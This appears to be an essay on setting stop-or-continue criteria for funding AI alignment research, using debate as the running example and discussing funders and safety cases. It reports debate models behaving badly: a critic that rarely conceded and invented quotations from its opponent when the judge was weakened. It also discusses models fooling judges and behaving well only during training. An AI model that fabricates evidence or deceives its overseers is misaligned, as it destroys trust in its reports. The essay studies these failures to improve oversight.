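*Hallmarks of Human-Machine Collaboration* (Kozierok, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2021) explains how the research organization MITRE evaluated these systems for DARPA. The evaluators used the program's goals to derive eight key properties of a successful system, such as contributing something meaningful to the work. For each property they listed hallmarks, which are observable signs that a system has it. Hallmarks of a meaningful contribution include taking the initiative when appropriate and giving responses of a suitable length.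 The evaluators counted how often some hallmarks appeared in conversation records. For others, they surveyed the human partners or asked outsiders to compare the results. They did not require every hallmark. A collaboration counted as worthwhile if it was easier, more enjoyable or more productive than working alone.

Hallmarks of a good debate about a research plan might be that:

- the critic identifies a specific flaw that an independent expert confirms
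- the critic concedes when the expert finds no serious flaw
- any words the critic attributes to the proposer appear in the proposal
- the judge checks the disputed point before deciding

Observers could have seen several of these fail at DeepMind without knowing the answers to the math problems. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded. When the team weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the proposer's solution.

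A survey of the judges would be a poor hallmark, since a persuasive but dishonest debater could leave them satisfied. Hallmarks also have no pass mark. To turn them into a kill criterion, a funder could require that experts confirm at least 60 percent of the critic's objections in 200 randomly chosen debates. Hallmarks would still be more useful for identifying bad debates than for confirming good ones, because a debate could show every hallmark and reach the wrong conclusion.

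### Objections to the criteria

Nobody can observe whether debate controls a system much more capable than people until such a system exists, and by then a failure could be dangerous. Passing a test before then shouldn't be treated as proof that debate will work, but failures can appear much earlier. Arcadia Alignment starts with checkable problems because it thinks debate training that can't help there almost certainly won't help on vaguer ones. A failure with weak models is less informative, since debate may need capable debaters. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the three pairs that benefited were the most capable. Funders should therefore give the most weight to results from the strongest models available.

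An unaligned model might also pass every test by behaving well only during training. DeepMind's team made a start on this problem by instructing the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because learned misbehavior may be harder to remove than an instruction. Kill criteria can't solve this problem, but they don't need to if they govern only whether research continues. The written criterion should state that a pass allows another year of work and does not permit deployment. Otherwise companies may present a pass as a safety certificate, much as some have advertised their selection for DARPA's quantum program.

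Both the researchers and the models could game any measure. Researchers might choose easy questions, as Harpy's designers chose a narrow grammar. Unpublished questions and an outside examiner would make that harder. To catch a model that fools its judge, the examiner needs a measure that isn't used in training. DeepMind noticed the falling accuracy only because it had held back the correct answers. Tasks without an answer key need expert review instead, which is slow and expensive, so a funder would have to budget for it from the start.

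AI models change faster than a research program moves through its phases, so a fixed target such as 80 percent accuracy could become trivial within a year even if debate contributed nothing. The draft criteria avoid this by comparing debate with an alternative that uses the same models. They would still have to specify how far the judge lags behind the debaters, because debate helps less when the judge is strong. In DeepMind's experiments, a round of rebuttal helped a weakened judge but made no difference with the normal one. Requiring the judge always to be one generation older than the debaters would keep the comparison roughly constant.

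Theorists can reasonably object that they cannot schedule a proof. Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a version of debate meant to avoid it in 2025. A three-year deadline would have ended the search too early. But a funder can limit spending without setting a date for a theorem, and can ask whether a theory's assumptions hold in practice. The 2025 version works only if small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues left a blank space in their safety argument for evidence about this assumption. Experimenters could measure how often it holds for real research questions, and either result would be useful to the theorists.

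Some funders may prefer to make many small bets and let them all run, which is probably right for small grants. A review takes staff time and saves little when most of the money is already spent, and the Hughes study of biologists suggests that tolerating early failure can help researchers explore. But alignment funders seem to have plenty of other work to support, which strengthens the case for stopping early. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, received more than 800 applications for a first round of 60 grants. A sensible compromise would be to let small grants expire and apply strict criteria to large renewals.

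The most difficult objection is that if powerful AI arrives within a few years, there may be no time to restart an agenda that a funder stopped by mistake. In the break-even formula for reviews, this raises the value of success and therefore the accuracy a review needs. But short timelines also make a false pass more harmful, because researchers cannot recover two years spent on a failing method. The better response is to make stopping less final. A funder could keep two or three people on debate after a failed human test, preserve the code and data, and state which result would restore funding. DARPA's quantum program already lets rejected companies return with new evidence.

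### Who could insist on criteria

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire to help researchers analyze how their work affects the risk of an AI catastrophe. Its questions cover how the work is supposed to reduce the risk, which hazards it directly affects, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. These are mostly versions of Heilmeier's "who cares?" Under its instructions, no single answer decides whether the work is relevant, so the sheet was not designed to stop any research. Hendrycks and Mazeika completed five sheets as examples, but there is little evidence that other researchers have used it. Busy researchers have little reason to fill out a voluntary form that doesn't affect funding.

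A funder has more power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers grants of up to £1 million through *The Alignment Project*. The British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), puts the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor. AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, subject to "milestone-based reporting", and uses the same terms for its other grants.

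This is stricter than it may sound, because a team has to do the work before it gets the money. AISI can withhold payment every month, but it still needs a criterion for doing so. The four weeks with a sponsor would be a natural time to write one. AISI would need an outside panel to judge the human test, because its own researchers helped write both the safety argument and the theorem about judges' time. It may also have to introduce any new rule through other grants, because it doesn't expect to run a similar program in 2026.

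ARIA asked applicants for its cancelled machine-learning award for most of the information a kill criterion needs, which is more than AISI's payment terms require. Its current cybersecurity projects are attacked regularly but don't have to meet a pass mark. Private funders could go further. Coefficient Giving, which supported Elasky and colleagues' work, and Schmidt Sciences can refuse to renew a grant without asking a minister or a legislature. They could start by asking each large grantee to name one result that would change its mind, and publishing the answer when the grant ends.

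A team inside an AI company doesn't depend on any of these funders. DeepMind's debate researchers published a frank list of their method's weaknesses and said they planned to continue. That decision is defensible given their results, but they and their managers made it, and outsiders have no formal role in the next decision. Company leaders can also stop a team for reasons unrelated to its results, as OpenAI's did with the Superalignment team.

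Safety cases may provide some outside pressure. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to producing them for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised similar documents. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety researchers for treating the safety case as a justification written after development. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

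A company that followed the older practice would draft its safety case when the research began, listing the assumptions that debate has to satisfy, with a test and a date for each. A regulator or outside auditor reading the finished case could ask for the original list and see which tests the company had failed, changed or never run.
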